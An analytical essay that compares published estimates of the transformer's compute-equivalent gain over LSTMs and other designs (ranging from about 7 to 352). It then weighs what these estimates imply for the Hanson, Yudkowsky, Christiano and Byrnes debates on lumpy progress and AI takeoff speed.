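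OpenAI's loss bends sharply in early 2026, but two broader capability indices show no such break. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR researchers hypothesized on December 5 that this mismatch may arise because models differ in how much they gain from producing more tokens before they answer. METR had reviewed the researchers' note less thoroughly than its usual reports.

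## Estimates of the transformer's share of progress

The recipes and records since 2019 all start from a transformer, so estimating the transformer's contribution means comparing it with the designs it replaced. Four groups have published compute-equivalent gains from such comparisons, ranging from about 7 to 352. Much of the spread is because the groups compared different things.

### Matching old translation systems with less compute

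One way to measure progress is to compare how much compute older and newer systems need to reach the same performance. Hernandez and Brown (2020) did this mainly for image recognition in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*. The compute needed to match AlexNet, the 2012 image classifier that set off the current wave of interest in neural networks, fell 44-fold in seven years. They also looked at English-French translation, and the transformer's inventors told them how far through training the transformer was when it matched older systems.

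The base transformer caught up with the 2014 sequence-to-sequence LSTM about 20% of the way through its run, so its gain was

4.0 × 10¹⁹ / (0.20 × 3.3 × 10¹⁸) ≈ 61

The big transformer caught up with GNMT about 68% of the way through, which gives

1.4 × 10²⁰ / (0.68 × 2.3 × 10¹⁹) ≈ 9

The figure of 61 covers three years of work by many people. GNMT already had attention, which the 2014 system lacked, and two more years of other improvements. Nine is therefore the better figure for the transformer as a single step, though part of it comes from keeping chips busier.

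The results of this method also depend on the level of performance the researcher picks. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, found that the compute needed for 60% accuracy in image recognition halved every 7.7 months, and the compute needed for 88% accuracy every 0.7 months. Hernandez and Brown's estimates similarly depended on training settings. A smoother learning-rate schedule often raised their measured gains by a factor of two to four without meaningfully affecting the final accuracy.

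Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, put the transformer's gain at 20 to 50. They did not train an LSTM to get this. They read it off the results table in "Attention Is All You Need", by comparing the base transformer's 3.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP with 7.7 × 10¹⁹ for an older system, and the big transformer's 2.3 × 10¹⁹ with 1.2 × 10²¹ for another. Both older systems are ensembles of convolutional translators. Against single systems, the same table gives a factor of three to seven. (Sanderson and colleagues also describe the first comparison as French, but the 7.7 × 10¹⁹ belongs to the German ensemble.)

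Their own experiments tested smaller components. They trained models like GPT-2 at two sizes for 50,000 steps each, adding one technique at a time to a plain baseline.

| Technique added | Gain at 50 million parameters | Gain at 110 million |
|---|---|---|
| Layer normalization | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary positions | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| Both, plus a faster way to compute attention | 3.48 | 1.80 |
| One set of keys and values for all heads | 0.67 | 0.93 |
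| Attention to only some earlier tokens | 0.52 | 0.96 |

Sanderson and colleagues call the first three rows "compute-independent" and the last two "compute-dependent", because the last two hurt the small model but did little harm to the larger one. The labels don't fit perfectly, since the combined gain in the third row roughly halved between the two sizes. Two sizes are too few to show much more than that small tests can either overstate or understate the gains at larger scale.

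Josephson (2025), a member of the team, wrote in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* that compute-dependent advances account for perhaps 99% of the cumulative gain. That is true only of the raw multipliers. The team's estimates for the compute-dependent advances (the transformer, sparse attention and mixtures of experts) multiply to between about 670 and 3,900, while those for layer normalization and rotary positions multiply to 2.8. On a logarithmic scale, the compute-dependent advances account for 86 to 89% of the gain, and the transformer alone for about 40%. These shares still depend on the generous estimate of 20 to 50 for the transformer.

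### A statistical fit to 231 language models

Anson Ho and eight colleagues tried to get the answer from the historical record. For *Algorithmic progress in language models*, they collected results for 231 models from 2012 to 2023 on WikiText-103, WikiText-2 and the Penn Treebank, and fitted one scaling law to all of them:

L = A/(N·q)^α + B/(D·r)^β

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The multipliers q and r stand for better methods and grow by a fixed percentage each year, so a newer model behaves as if it had more parameters and data than it has. The group tried about 90 versions of the formula and checked how well each predicted results not used to fit it.

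In the preferred version of the fit, the compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months (95% confidence interval: 4.5 to 14.3 months). Between 2014 and 2023, that amounts to a 22,000-fold gain from better methods, including better data, which the fit can't separate out. Raw training compute grew about a million-fold over the same years.

To isolate the transformer's effect, Ho and colleagues added a constant that lowers the loss of every transformer by the same percentage. The best fit was a 4.6% reduction. Loss falls so slowly with compute that a non-transformer would need 7.2 times as much compute to make up the difference. The 95% interval for that multiple is 3.3 to 45.7.

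The transformer's share is ln 7.2 / ln 22,000, or about 20%. The ends of the interval give 12% and 38%. At one halving every 8.4 months, a factor of 7.2 takes about two years. Epoch AI, the research group where most of the team worked, estimates by the same method that the 2022 Chinchilla correction to how laboratories split compute between model size and data was worth 8 to 16 months of progress.

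Ho and colleagues cite Hernandez and Brown's 61-fold gain for the transformer as an example before giving their own estimate. Later writers sometimes attribute that figure, rounded to 60, to Ho and colleagues. The two estimates are compatible. Hernandez and Brown's covers three years of progress in translation, starting from a system without attention. Ho and colleagues' measures how much better transformers predict text than the other designs in the dataset, after accounting for a yearly trend that captures steady improvement over the period. Since most transformers in the data are recent, that trend may well include some of the transformer's contribution.

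The conversion from 4.6% to a factor of 7.2 is sensitive to how quickly loss falls with compute. It implies an exponent of about 0.024. With the exponent of 0.050 that Kaplan and colleagues measured in transformers, the same 4.6% would convert to a factor of only 2.6.

The 4.6% figure may be too low. On WikiText-103, a transformer with 151 million parameters had a loss 0.32 lower than a recurrent network of the same size, about twice what a 4.6% reduction would give. This is only one pair of models, and they differed in other ways too, but the gap also casts doubt on how the study divided credit for progress. Ho and colleagues used Shapley values, a technique from game theory that adds the factors in every possible order and averages what each contributes. For the step from a 2016 LSTM to Baevski and Auli's 2018 transformer, this assigned 79% of the improvement to having more parameters and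 only 21% to better methods. Across the whole period, it assigned 60 to 95% to more compute and data and 5 to 40% to better methods.

A larger limitation is that the main formula gives every transformer the same percentage advantage. The gain therefore barely changes with scale, from 6.6 at 10²² FLOP to 7.2 at 10²⁵ FLOP. The group also tested versions with different or changing exponents, and these predicted the data nearly as well. So the historical record doesn't show whether the transformer's advantage is a fixed factor or grows with compute budgets.

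Its evidence on timing is not much clearer. Allowing the rate of progress to change once, at the start of 2017, produced a marked speedup, but placing the change in neighbouring years did not. If the transformer had caused a lasting speedup, those years should have shown at least some of it. The confidence intervals are too wide to rule out a moderate effect.

### Whitfill's objection

Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, raised a more basic problem. The formula assumes that all laboratories in a given year have equally good methods. In practice their methods differ in quality, and a laboratory decides how much to spend on a training run after seeing how well its methods work in small tests.

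If the laboratories with the best methods also use the most data, the fit credits the data with some of the methods' effect and so understates progress in methods. It overstates that progress if laboratories with good methods use less data because they can win without more. Whitfill simulated both cases with a true improvement of 45% a year. The estimate was 16.5% when the correlation between data and method quality was 0.5, and 93% when it was −0.5. The exact figures depend on how much the simulation assumes laboratories differ.

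Whitfill doesn't know which case is real but gives some evidence that Ho and colleagues overstated the rate of progress. Controlled experiments, which keep the method fixed, find that loss falls with data at an exponent of about 0.37, while Ho and colleagues' fit gave about 0.04. The rate of progress is the yearly improvement in loss divided by this exponent, so a first guess is that their estimate is about nine times too high.

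Taken literally, that would reduce the 22,000 to its ninth root, about 3. This can't be right if the transformer alone was worth more than that, and Whitfill warns that the two exponents could differ for many other reasons. Ho and colleagues attribute the difference to the scale of the models in their data.

The transformer's 20% share is more reliable than either of the two numbers used to calculate it. Both ln 7.2 and ln 22,000 come from dividing an improvement in loss by much the same exponents, so an error in those exponents largely cancels in their ratio. A bias in the yearly trend would not cancel, so it would also bias the 20%.

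### Training both designs side by side

Gundlach and colleagues at MIT ran experiments in which they controlled the method and the compute. They first looked for the 22,000-fold gain by replacing modern components of a 3.6-million-parameter transformer with older ones, one at a time.

| Modern component | Older component | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| RMSNorm before each step | RMSNorm after each step | 1.87 |
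| Adam optimizer | SGD | 1.67 |
| Rotary positions | Sine waves | 1.44 |
| Gated feed-forward step | Ungated | 1.17 |
| Newer learning-rate schedule | 2017 schedule | under 1.05 |

Even these small numbers overstate the components' contribution. Multiplying the separate gains from four changes, in the activation function, normalization, positions and schedule, predicts a combined gain of 3.55 times. When the group reverted all four at once, reaching the same loss took only 1.33 times as much compute. They compare reverting a single change to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it may run worse than it did in a Model T because the other parts don't suit it. This doesn't happen with every set of changes, since Sanderson and colleagues' techniques combined almost exactly as multiplication predicts.

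The full gain from LSTM to modern transformer was a factor of 7.9 at this level of loss. Multiplying that by published estimates for mixtures of experts (2), better data (3) and better tokenizers (1.6) gives a total of 76, which is about 1/290 of 22,000.

Gundlach and colleagues suspected that the missing gain appears only at larger scale. They trained transformers of 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs of 1.6 to 20.5 million on the same web text, with the same tokenizer and a separate search for the best learning rate for each design. At the lowest loss they compared, the transformer's gain had risen from 7.9 to 29. The fitted curves were

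LSTM: L = 1.9 + 39.7·C^(−0.067)

2017-style transformer: L = 1.9 + 74.9·C^(−0.089)

A modern transformer had an exponent of 0.093, almost the same as the 2017 version's, so eight years of refinements to the design had barely changed it. The exponent changed with the step from LSTM to transformer. With these exponents, an LSTM's budget must grow 21-fold to keep up with a transformer whose budget grows tenfold. In Droppo and Elibol's speech experiments, the equivalent figure was 15-fold.

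If the curves are extended, a transformer with 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the budget Gundlach and colleagues use for 2023, would reach a loss of about 2.71. An LSTM would need about 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP to reach the same loss, or 1,400 times as much. Gundlach and colleagues report a factor of 1,309, and rounding in the exponents could explain the difference. They split this into a factor of 352 for replacing the LSTM with a transformer and a factor of 3.7 for the Chinchilla correction, which they calculated from existing scaling laws instead of measuring. At 2017 budgets, they estimate a 77-fold gain from the transformer.

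People often quote larger totals from the first version of this work. Forethought cites a gain of 91 for the transformer at 2017 compute and a total of 21,400 by 2025. MIT FutureTech's *linkpost on the origins of algorithmic progress in ai*, which announced the research, attributes 91% of the total to the transformer and the Chinchilla correction. The revised total is 3,360. It stops at 2023 instead of 2025, but going by the revised curves, that explains only about half of the drop on a logarithmic scale. The rest comes from new estimates, which shows how easily an extrapolation this long can change.

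The main estimates compare as follows.

| Source | Older design | Where they compare | Transformer's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | 2014 LSTM translator | That system's quality | 61 |
| Hernandez and Brown | GNMT | That system's quality | 9 |
| Sanderson and colleagues | Ensembles of convolutional translators | Those systems' quality | 20–50 |
| Ho and colleagues | All other designs in the data | 10²⁵ FLOP | 7.2 |
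| Gundlach and colleagues | One-layer LSTM | High loss, small runs | 7.9 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | One-layer LSTM | Lower loss, small runs | 29 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | One-layer LSTM | 2017 compute, extrapolated | 77 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | One-layer LSTM | 2023 compute, extrapolated | 352 |

### From a gain to a share

The revised figures imply this division of the gain from better methods up to 2023.

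| Change | Gain | Orders of magnitude | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352 | 2.5 | 72% |
| Chinchilla correction | 3.7 | 0.6 | 16% |
| Innovations with a constant gain | 2.6 | 0.4 | 12% |
| Total | 3,360 | 3.5 | 100% |

The first share is ln 352 / ln 3,360, or 5.86 / 8.12. By this estimate, one change of architecture produced almost three quarters of the progress in methods. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that such progress is more "punctuated" than smooth trends suggest. This is the strongest quantitative support so far for treating the transformer as a lump.

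The 72% is a share of the progress they could reconstruct, though, and that total omits gains from better data and tokenizers. Including their own estimates for these, factors of 3 and 1.6, raises the total to about 16,000 and lowers the transformer's share to about 60%. Using Ho and colleagues' total of 22,000 gives 59%.

The estimates of the constant gains may also be too low. Gundlach and colleagues assume that mixtures of experts give at most a factor of 2 at any scale. Forethought cites two studies that found larger gains, a factor of 7 at 10²² FLOP in one and 20 at 10²⁰ FLOP in the other, and in both the gain was still growing with scale. Using a factor of 7 instead of 2 would by itself lower the transformer's share to about 60%. If the gain does grow with scale, the transformer isn't the only design change that becomes more valuable at larger scales.

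An estimate of 55 to 75% seems reasonable if the extrapolated 352 is about right. Ho and colleagues' estimate of 20% is much lower, mainly because their formula doesn't let the transformer's advantage grow with compute.

### Why compute and the transformer don't separate cleanly

These estimates are all shares of the progress in methods, but laboratories also used far more compute. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that raw training compute grew by about seven orders of magnitude and that better methods added another 3.5, of which 2.5 came from the transformer. By these figures, the transformer accounts for roughly a quarter of the growth in effective compute (raw compute multiplied by the gain from better methods), and raw compute for two thirds. By Ho and colleagues' figures, the transformer's share is about 8%.

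But adding them up this way assumes that the two contributions are independent, and by Gundlach and colleagues' own results they aren't.

If a laboratory using LSTMs in 2017 switches to transformers first, the switch is worth a factor of 77, and all the later growth in its budget counts as progress from compute. If it scales up LSTMs until 2023 and then switches, the switch is worth a factor of 352. The laboratory ends up with the same model either way. The difference, a factor of 4.6, exists only because the laboratory has both the transformer and the bigger budget, and the data can't determine which should get the credit. Splitting it evenly, as a Shapley value would, gives the transformer a factor of about 165, or 2.2 orders of magnitude.

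The problem gets worse if the starting point is further back. The two fitted curves, extended to lower compute, cross at around 3 × 10¹² FLOP, where the transformer's advantage disappears. Measured from there, the whole gain depends on extra compute, but most of that compute would have been much less useful without the transformer.

The choice of reference also changes how fast methods seem to improve. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts transformers. Their efficiency grows by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs, but stays at a constant factor of 2 relative to ordinary transformers. The growth comes from the transformer's advantage over the LSTM, which increases with compute without any new invention. In a historical trend, this growth would look like a steady stream of new ideas. Forethought calculates from the first version's numbers that the total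 gain would fall from a factor of 21,400 to 155 if compute stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP throughout.

Economic models of AI progress usually have separate terms for methods and compute. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) define algorithmic efficiency as the inverse of the compute needed for a given capability, and acknowledge that a fuller account would let this efficiency depend on scale. They also note that Gundlach and colleagues' results are evidence against simply multiplying algorithmic efficiency by compute.

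None of these calculations accounts for the possibility that the transformer was a reason to buy the compute. Ho and colleagues mention this as a way their estimate could be too low. It is a milder form of Branwen's argument, and scaling curves cannot test it.

### How well the 352 holds up

The largest transformer in these experiments had less than half the parameters of the 2017 base model, and all the final runs together took three days on eight GPUs. The LSTM runs stopped short of 10¹⁷ FLOP. A post in Epoch AI's newsletter, by a co-author of *Algorithmic progress in language models*, describes the first version as "heroically extrapolating out five orders of magnitude".

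Gundlach and colleagues tested how much this matters by varying the gap between the LSTM's exponent and the transformer's by 25% in either direction. When they held the curves in place at 10¹⁶ FLOP, where they had data, the total gain ranged from 485 to 35,860. If the other factors stay the same, the transformer's own gain would range from about 50 to 3,700. Its share would vary much less, from 63% to 78%, because the total rises and falls with it. The experiments are therefore much stronger evidence on whether the transformer was the largest single improvement in methods than on how large it was.

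Better tuning could narrow the gap between LSTMs and transformers. Both got the same kind of learning-rate search, but researchers have spent years working out how to scale transformers and very little time on scaling LSTMs. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that "golden" settings might exist that would change the LSTM's slope. Something similar happened with SGD, which researchers long considered unsuitable for transformers until others found settings that nearly closed the gap with Adam. The study's transformer exponent agrees well with earlier studies, so at least that half of the comparison looks sound.

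Text length also affects the comparison, but it could favor either architecture. All the models read passages of 128 tokens. Kaplan's LSTMs fell behind mainly after the first hundred tokens, so passages this short leave out much of the transformer's advantage. But the LSTMs' training signals could travel back through only 32 tokens, which made it harder for them to learn connections even within these short passages.

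The experiments also measure compute in arithmetic operations rather than running time, so the 352 figure leaves out the transformer's more efficient use of chips. The gain would have been larger for a laboratory paying for chips by the hour.

According to the Epoch AI post, a few changes whose value grows with scale probably explain much of the measured progress, which makes most earlier estimates misleading. But the post argues that they probably don't explain all of it. The first version's results imply that methods improved about 2.2-fold a year, whereas the post's best guess for recent progress, including training after pretraining, is 10-fold a year, with a range of 2 to 50. Capabilities also improved over the preceding year without much growth in training compute, which an old idea gaining value with scale can't easily explain. Better data is a likelier cause, and Gundlach and colleagues'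 experiments don't cover it.

The choice of LSTM is the most serious problem with using the 352 figure to measure what happened in June 2017. The baseline is a single LSTM layer of a kind that Gundlach and colleagues say would have been available in 2012, and its published settings include no attention. The comparison therefore credits the transformer with attention, which Bahdanau introduced in 2014, and with residual connections and layer normalization, although a good recurrent translator in 2016 already had attention and residual connections.

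The transformers gained layers as they grew, from one at the smallest size to about sixteen at the largest, while the LSTM only got wider. The group also tried two LSTM layers, which did worse than one at every size, but Hochreiter's group had found that LSTM layers stack badly without residual connections and normalization. Some of the difference in slope may therefore come from depth, and techniques from 2015 and 2016 would have made deeper LSTMs possible too.

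How much of the gain to credit to the 2017 paper depends on which ingredient steepens the scaling curve. If an LSTM with attention and residual connections scaled as well as a transformer, most of the 352-fold gain would come from several ideas from 2014 to 2016 combined, and removing recurrence would have added a roughly constant factor. If it scaled like the plain LSTM, the 2017 paper would deserve nearly all the credit. Gundlach and colleagues did not train an LSTM with these additions, but Merity's and Lei's results suggest that it would have competed much better than the plain LSTM, at least at moderate sizes.

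## What each side of the takeoff debate concludes from the case

### Scoring the 2008 predictions

Fifteen years after Hanson and Yudkowsky's 2008 debate, *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* scored the predictions they had made in it. It gave the point to whichever man's readers would have been less surprised by what happened.

Yudkowsky was clearly right to dismiss Cyc, a huge hand-written database of facts that Hanson thought promising, and to expect AI to arrive before computer simulations of scanned human brains.

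Hanson gets three points, and the transformer is relevant to two of them. He expected AI designs to converge, which would make it easier for systems to share what they had learned. Some commenters disputed the point about sharing, because laboratories still train most new language models from scratch. He also expected an improvement to one system to help others, and a better transformer now helps with speech, images and text. The third point is about compute. Yudkowsky had guessed that a desktop computer from 2008, or even 1996, could run a mind about as smart as a human's, while Hanson thought AI mostly succeeded when hardware became cheap enough to use old methods "more vigorously".

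The reviewer was less sure who was right about insights. Yudkowsky had estimated that human-level AI still needed about ten, though he also said it might need only one or two. The reviewer thought the record looked much more like Hanson's many small improvements, partly because of Altman's remark about GPT-4, but listed the question as hard to judge.

A commenter objected that the transformer's key idea was very simple and that GPT-4 differed from GPT-3 mainly in compute and the engineering needed to use it. The commenter argued that the first system to reach a new level is full of hacks that later prove unnecessary, and expected a very simple program to match GPT-4 within two or three years, with at most two real insights beyond GPT-3. Several developers had passed GPT-4 by 2026, but Kimi K2.5, for example, has a newer version of almost every part of the 2017 design. Whether that refutes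 the commenter depends on which of those changes count as insights.

The objection also supports Yudkowsky less than it seems to. He expected a few ideas to produce large advances without much hardware, while Hanson expected progress to require many ideas and a lot of hardware. In 2008, neither described a third possibility, in which one simple idea is followed by an enormous increase in compute.

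Another commenter asked which would have helped researchers in 2008 more, the transformer paper or a shipment of modern chips, and chose the paper. The reviewer agreed. Arithmetic partly supports them. The fastest supercomputer of 2008 performed about 10¹⁵ operations per second. At full speed, it could have trained GPT-1 in about a day, but it would have needed ten years to train GPT-3.

### Why Christiano and Shulman expect smaller jumps

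In a 2021 online discussion, Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky argued about what this kind of history implies for the future. Carl Shulman, a researcher who joined the discussion, said past ideas were "not so concentrated and lumpy" that the law of large numbers fails when thousands or millions of people contribute. He expected wildly accelerating progress once AI systems improve AI, but thought it would take a "separate, additional miracle" for one algorithm to produce an unprecedented leap at the same time. His view is therefore compatible with a fast takeoff, as long as the speed comes from AI improving AI rather than from a single discovery.

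Christiano argued that a small group can make a giant improvement where few people have tried, but that this gets harder as more people and money go into a problem. He thought the transformer was a much smaller jump than AlexNet and expected later jumps to keep shrinking. He said that within a few years he would be very surprised if a clever innovation helped more than spending four times as much on compute.

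Yudkowsky asked whether the transformer would have passed that test in 2017. Christiano first guessed that it wouldn't, then read off a gain of about 100 times for English-German translation and 10 times for English-French from the original paper. He accepted this as evidence against his view. Yudkowsky suggested having someone check such a surprising claim, although he noted that the check might not help his case.

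The advice was good, because the results table in "Attention Is All You Need" doesn't show a 100-fold reduction in training compute for German. The largest reduction is about 55-fold, relative to an ensemble of eight networks, and the reductions relative to single systems are at least three- to sevenfold. Christiano conceded more than he needed to, although Hernandez and Brown's later estimate of a 9-fold reduction is still above his limit of 4.

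These factors are easier to judge when converted into years. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute budgets of notable models grew 4.1-fold a year. At that rate, a g-fold gain equals ln g / ln 4.1 years of growth in compute.

| Gain | Source | Years of compute growth |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Christiano's limit | 1.0 |
| 7.2 | Ho and colleagues | 1.4 |
| 9 | Hernandez and Brown | 1.6 |
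| 77 | Gundlach and colleagues, at 2017 compute | 3.1 |
| 352 | Gundlach and colleagues, at 2023 compute | 4.2 |

A jump of a year and a half is large for one paper, but a competitor with more money could make up for it. Four years would be much harder to make up. So the gradualist reading depends heavily on which estimate is right, and the larger estimates rely on long extrapolations from an LSTM without attention.

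Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, doubted that historical evidence of this kind was relevant at all. He argued that whether an efficient algorithm for human-level reasoning exists is a fact about algorithms, and that the growth of ships and bridges is little evidence about it. Cotra answered that the historical studies address a narrower question, which is how often someone finds an innovation that greatly improves a technology when people put a lot of effort into improving it. That question applies to both AI and bridges because people put a lot of effort into improving both, even if the two have little else in common.

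Yudkowsky preferred the example of the Wright brothers' aeroplane, which flew when earlier machines had not. Cotra pointed out that the first flight had no immediate effect on anything many people were paying to improve, such as the cost per mile of travel. The transformer's early results fit her description well, since it improved translation by a few points and took fifteen months to set a record on WikiText-103.

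Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) had debated a related assumption that September. Yudkowsky denied that an AI with 19 of the 20 critical insights must have 95% of the ability of a later system with all 20. He said AlphaGo added little to existing AI technology but still broke the trend in Go. The transformer's precursors are mixed evidence on this question. Facebook's convolutional translator had most of the transformer's parts and came within about two BLEU points of the base model, though it used three times the compute. The 2016 classifier by Parikh and colleagues also had many of the parts, including self-attention without recurrence, but it couldn't generate text.

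### When a similar idea would cause a fast takeoff

Christiano dismissed the step from LSTM to transformer partly because he thought LSTMs had still been improving with scale. He said he would be surprised if an innovation turned an algorithm that wasn't scaling into one that was. Yudkowsky suspected that the older methods would have failed outright, or levelled off, at GPT-1's scale. That guess looks wrong, since RNMT+, a recurrent translation model three times the size of GPT-1, worked very well.

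This is why Christiano's condition, from his exchange with Branwen, requires that researchers already have far more compute than their methods can use. A much more efficient method could then use the whole budget at once. A design whose advantage grows with compute produces no such jump if budgets are still small when it arrives. Its benefits appear only as fast as people buy chips, which is roughly what happened between GPT-1 and GPT-3.

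The MIT curves suggest that the transformer's advantage over the LSTM about doubles with each tenfold increase in the transformer's budget. If a similar design went unnoticed while budgets grew 100,000-fold, its advantage when discovered would be about 40 times larger than at the start. Forethought answers that such a large advantage would be hard to overlook for that long.

Christiano also considered a second route, in which a modest improvement makes large training runs worthwhile and companies scale up extremely fast. He doubted this would happen near the end, because by then companies would have done most of the scaling they could afford.

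*New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026), by the blogger Scott Alexander, argues that the compute for a new design would already be available. ChatGPT came out five years after the transformer, and Alexander attributes most of that delay to scaling up, which companies have now done. That meets half of Christiano's condition, but Alexander thinks the other half fails because language models still improve with more compute. If they stop improving, he expects a few months of confusion while laboratories try the proposals they already have, and then progress resuming from the same place at the same rate.

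The last step is the weakest. The transformer improved faster with compute than the LSTM did, so a successor might also change the rate.

Gundlach and colleagues see the record as long periods of refinement interrupted by rare changes of architecture. This favours Yudkowsky's view that single insights can be large, but not his old view that a small team could succeed with modest hardware, because the largest gains required the largest budgets. They conclude that algorithmic progress has helped developers with a lot of compute more than smaller developers. A small team that found the next transformer might therefore need a well-funded partner before the discovery was worth much, unless the new design worked very differently.

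### Byrnes on the next paradigm

Steven Byrnes does expect a design that works very differently. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, he estimates that the efficiency of the core learning method has improved less than tenfold since 2018. If so, soon after adopting the transformer, the field came close to the greatest efficiency it could reach with the data and hardware it had. Byrnes takes this as a sign that machine learning researchers usually get most of the available efficiency out of any one approach quickly. A new paradigm would then need little refinement between its first promising results and its full power, and the world would have little time to react.

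Byrnes loosely associates the premise about ceilings with Christiano, who draws nearly the opposite conclusion about takeoff. They disagree about whether a much more powerful approach remains to be discovered. Byrnes says the analogy with language models isn't very strong evidence either way.

His main evidence is the brain. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) he argues that the human cortex is more or less one uniform learning algorithm, simple enough for a small genome to specify, and that nobody yet knows how it works. He guesses that someone could train a human-level AI of this kind from scratch on a single gaming GPU. Getting from the first impressive result to superintelligence might take 0 to 30 person-years of research, whereas in the forecast *AI 2027* AI systems and people spend millions of person-years on it. The scaling curves for LSTMs and transformers play a minor part in his case. They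 show that two learning algorithms can get different returns from compute, which is a much weaker claim than that a third would need only one GPU.

One reply to *Foom & Doom 1* is that modern language models also have a simple core, which a 30-page guide could explain, yet it took many years of research to develop. Developers could also combine a new paradigm with existing language models, which would make the transition smoother. Another commenter noted that several newer designs, including xLSTM and Mamba, match the transformer without greatly exceeding it, and inferred that they share a bottleneck and that most gains come from scale. Someone answered that the whole approach might have this bottleneck. Byrnes could accept that, since he wants to abandon the approach.

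The history of recurrent networks is a problem for the claim about ceilings. LSTMs were twenty years old in 2017, and Hochreiter's group later improved them to match transformers, partly with techniques that were already available in 2017. LSTMs had evidently been far below their ceiling for a long time. Byrnes could reply that few people had pushed recurrent language models hard, but the same would be true of a new paradigm developed by a small group. Thousands of researchers with growing budgets refined the transformer, so its history is weak evidence of how fast a handful of people would approach a new paradigm's ceiling.

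Byrnes also had to explain why nobody had already found the better algorithm, given how much it would be worth. He compared it to the Riemann hypothesis, which was still unproved despite a million-dollar prize and might have an elegant proof. Researchers proved the hypothesis with AI in November 2026. The example still shows that an answer can go undiscovered for a very long time, but it now also shows that people can find such an answer once companies have spent enormous sums on AI.

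The proof doesn't refute his main view. In a June 2026 update to *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective*, he stood by the post but regretted the word "plateau". He wrote that chess programs also keep improving but aren't going to take over the world. He now says that language models may keep getting better at some things while staying bad at others that matter more. A better test of his view, which he proposed in 2025, is whether an AI can found a company and grow it to a billion dollars in yearly revenue without human help.

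### Hanson and Yudkowsky on language models

Yudkowsky has wavered over whether the transformer was a large insight. In September 2021 he included it, with a question mark, in a list of possible key insights. In the discussion with Christiano and Cotra, he said human-level AI would take at least one more big insight, and perhaps two to four. Christiano asked whether the transformer was a big insight, and whether adding attention to LSTMs was one. Yudkowsky said it was hard to give a historical verdict, then answered "no".

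Yudkowsky's own example of a big insight was learning how to train deep networks without the training signals exploding or dying out. Christiano thought that looked like an accumulation of small insights, with residual connections the biggest of them, and Yudkowsky himself added better starting values for the parameters to the list. They agreed on most of the events but not on how many insights there had been.

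By 2025 Yudkowsky had a firmer view. *What Good Does Knowledge of LLMs Do?*, from the online supplement to his book with Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, calls the transformer "a large breakthrough developed by a handful of people at Google". It adds that current AIs would not exist without the transformer, which is close to Branwen's claim and open to the same doubts. It concludes cautiously that the next breakthrough of that size "might or might not" take AI past a critical threshold, and that policymakers should know how long the last one took and how few people it needed.

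Hanson restated his position in March 2023 in *AI Risk Again*, which discusses ChatGPT but doesn't mention the transformer by name. He still expected innovations to be tiny compared with the world economy. He granted that the arrival of humans, farming and industry may each have come from a single innovation, but said these were the three biggest in history and that large parts of the existing world grew together each time. He argued that a foom would also require one venture to keep its key innovation from all the others while it grew. He thought systems that predict the next token would need great skill at designing and testing new architectures before they could even attempt a foom.

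Hanson's view about lumpiness had also shaped his view of timing. He told AI Impacts in 2019 that human-level AI is unlikely to be only about five years away if progress isn't especially lumpy and nobody knows how far there is to go. This was reasonable if the small steps kept coming at their usual speed. But small steps can come faster than usual, and laboratories have since taken them very quickly.

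In the 2021 discussion, Christiano gave a one-in-three chance that AI would prove the Riemann hypothesis before the world economy was growing at a sustained 7% a year. Yudkowsky thought that order of events would fit his view better than Christiano's. The proof has since come first, which slightly favors Yudkowsky's view. But events with a one-in-three chance happen often, and Christiano added that such a proof wouldn't surprise him much. The forecast was also about whether striking abilities come before economic effects, which could happen whether progress is lumpy or granular.

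### Arguing from one case

All these writers want to know how often something like the transformer happens, but one example isn't enough to estimate the rate. If such innovations arrive independently at a constant rate, and there has been exactly one in the fourteen years since AlexNet, the 95% confidence interval for the expected number over fourteen years runs from 0.025 to 5.6. The true rate could be one every two and a half years or one every 550 years.

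Alexander reasons that because nine years have passed since the transformer, the next equally important advance has a 50% chance of coming within another nine years and a 25% chance of coming within three. He assumes that the present is a random moment in the gap between two advances. If T years have passed, the chance that the next advance comes within r more years is then r/(T + r), which gives one half for nine years and one quarter for three. The same formula gives a 10% chance of waiting more than 81 years. Alexander treats the nine-year figure as an upper bound because the number of researchers is growing so fast. That may be right, but it depends on a separate argument about research effort, which the date of the transformer can't support.

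Christiano's claim that the jumps are shrinking has a similar weakness. His examples of a small group beating a large field were AlexNet and the transformer, and almost any trend can be fitted to two points. People also discuss the transformer because it was unusually successful, so it shows roughly how large the largest recent innovation was but provides little evidence about the size of a typical one.

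Hanson describes many insights of small scope and a few of large scope, which is consistent with either side's view. Suppose there have been 1,000 innovations, and the number larger than size s falls in proportion to 1/s. The biggest would typically be about 1,000 times the size of the smallest and account for around a seventh of the total. If the number falls as 1/s² instead, the biggest would typically be about 32 times the size of the smallest and account for less than 2% of the total. Both distributions fit Hanson's description, but only the first would give much support to people who expect a decisive insight.

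Google's experience with the transformer shows that even a very large idea may not keep its inventor ahead for long. Yudkowsky's 2008 scenario requires the idea to stay within one project, and Hanson is right that this is a demanding extra condition. Secrecy might meet it, but Google published the transformer, so this case doesn't test how well secrecy would work.

Sharing an idea does not make its effects gradual, though. If a laboratory published a method worth four years of compute growth, every well-funded rival could make the same jump within months. No single company would dominate, but governments would have no more time to prepare than if one did. Publication could also weaken limits on compute. If a treaty capped the size of training runs and someone then published a method that was ten times as efficient, anyone could train a model within the cap that used to need ten times the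 limit.
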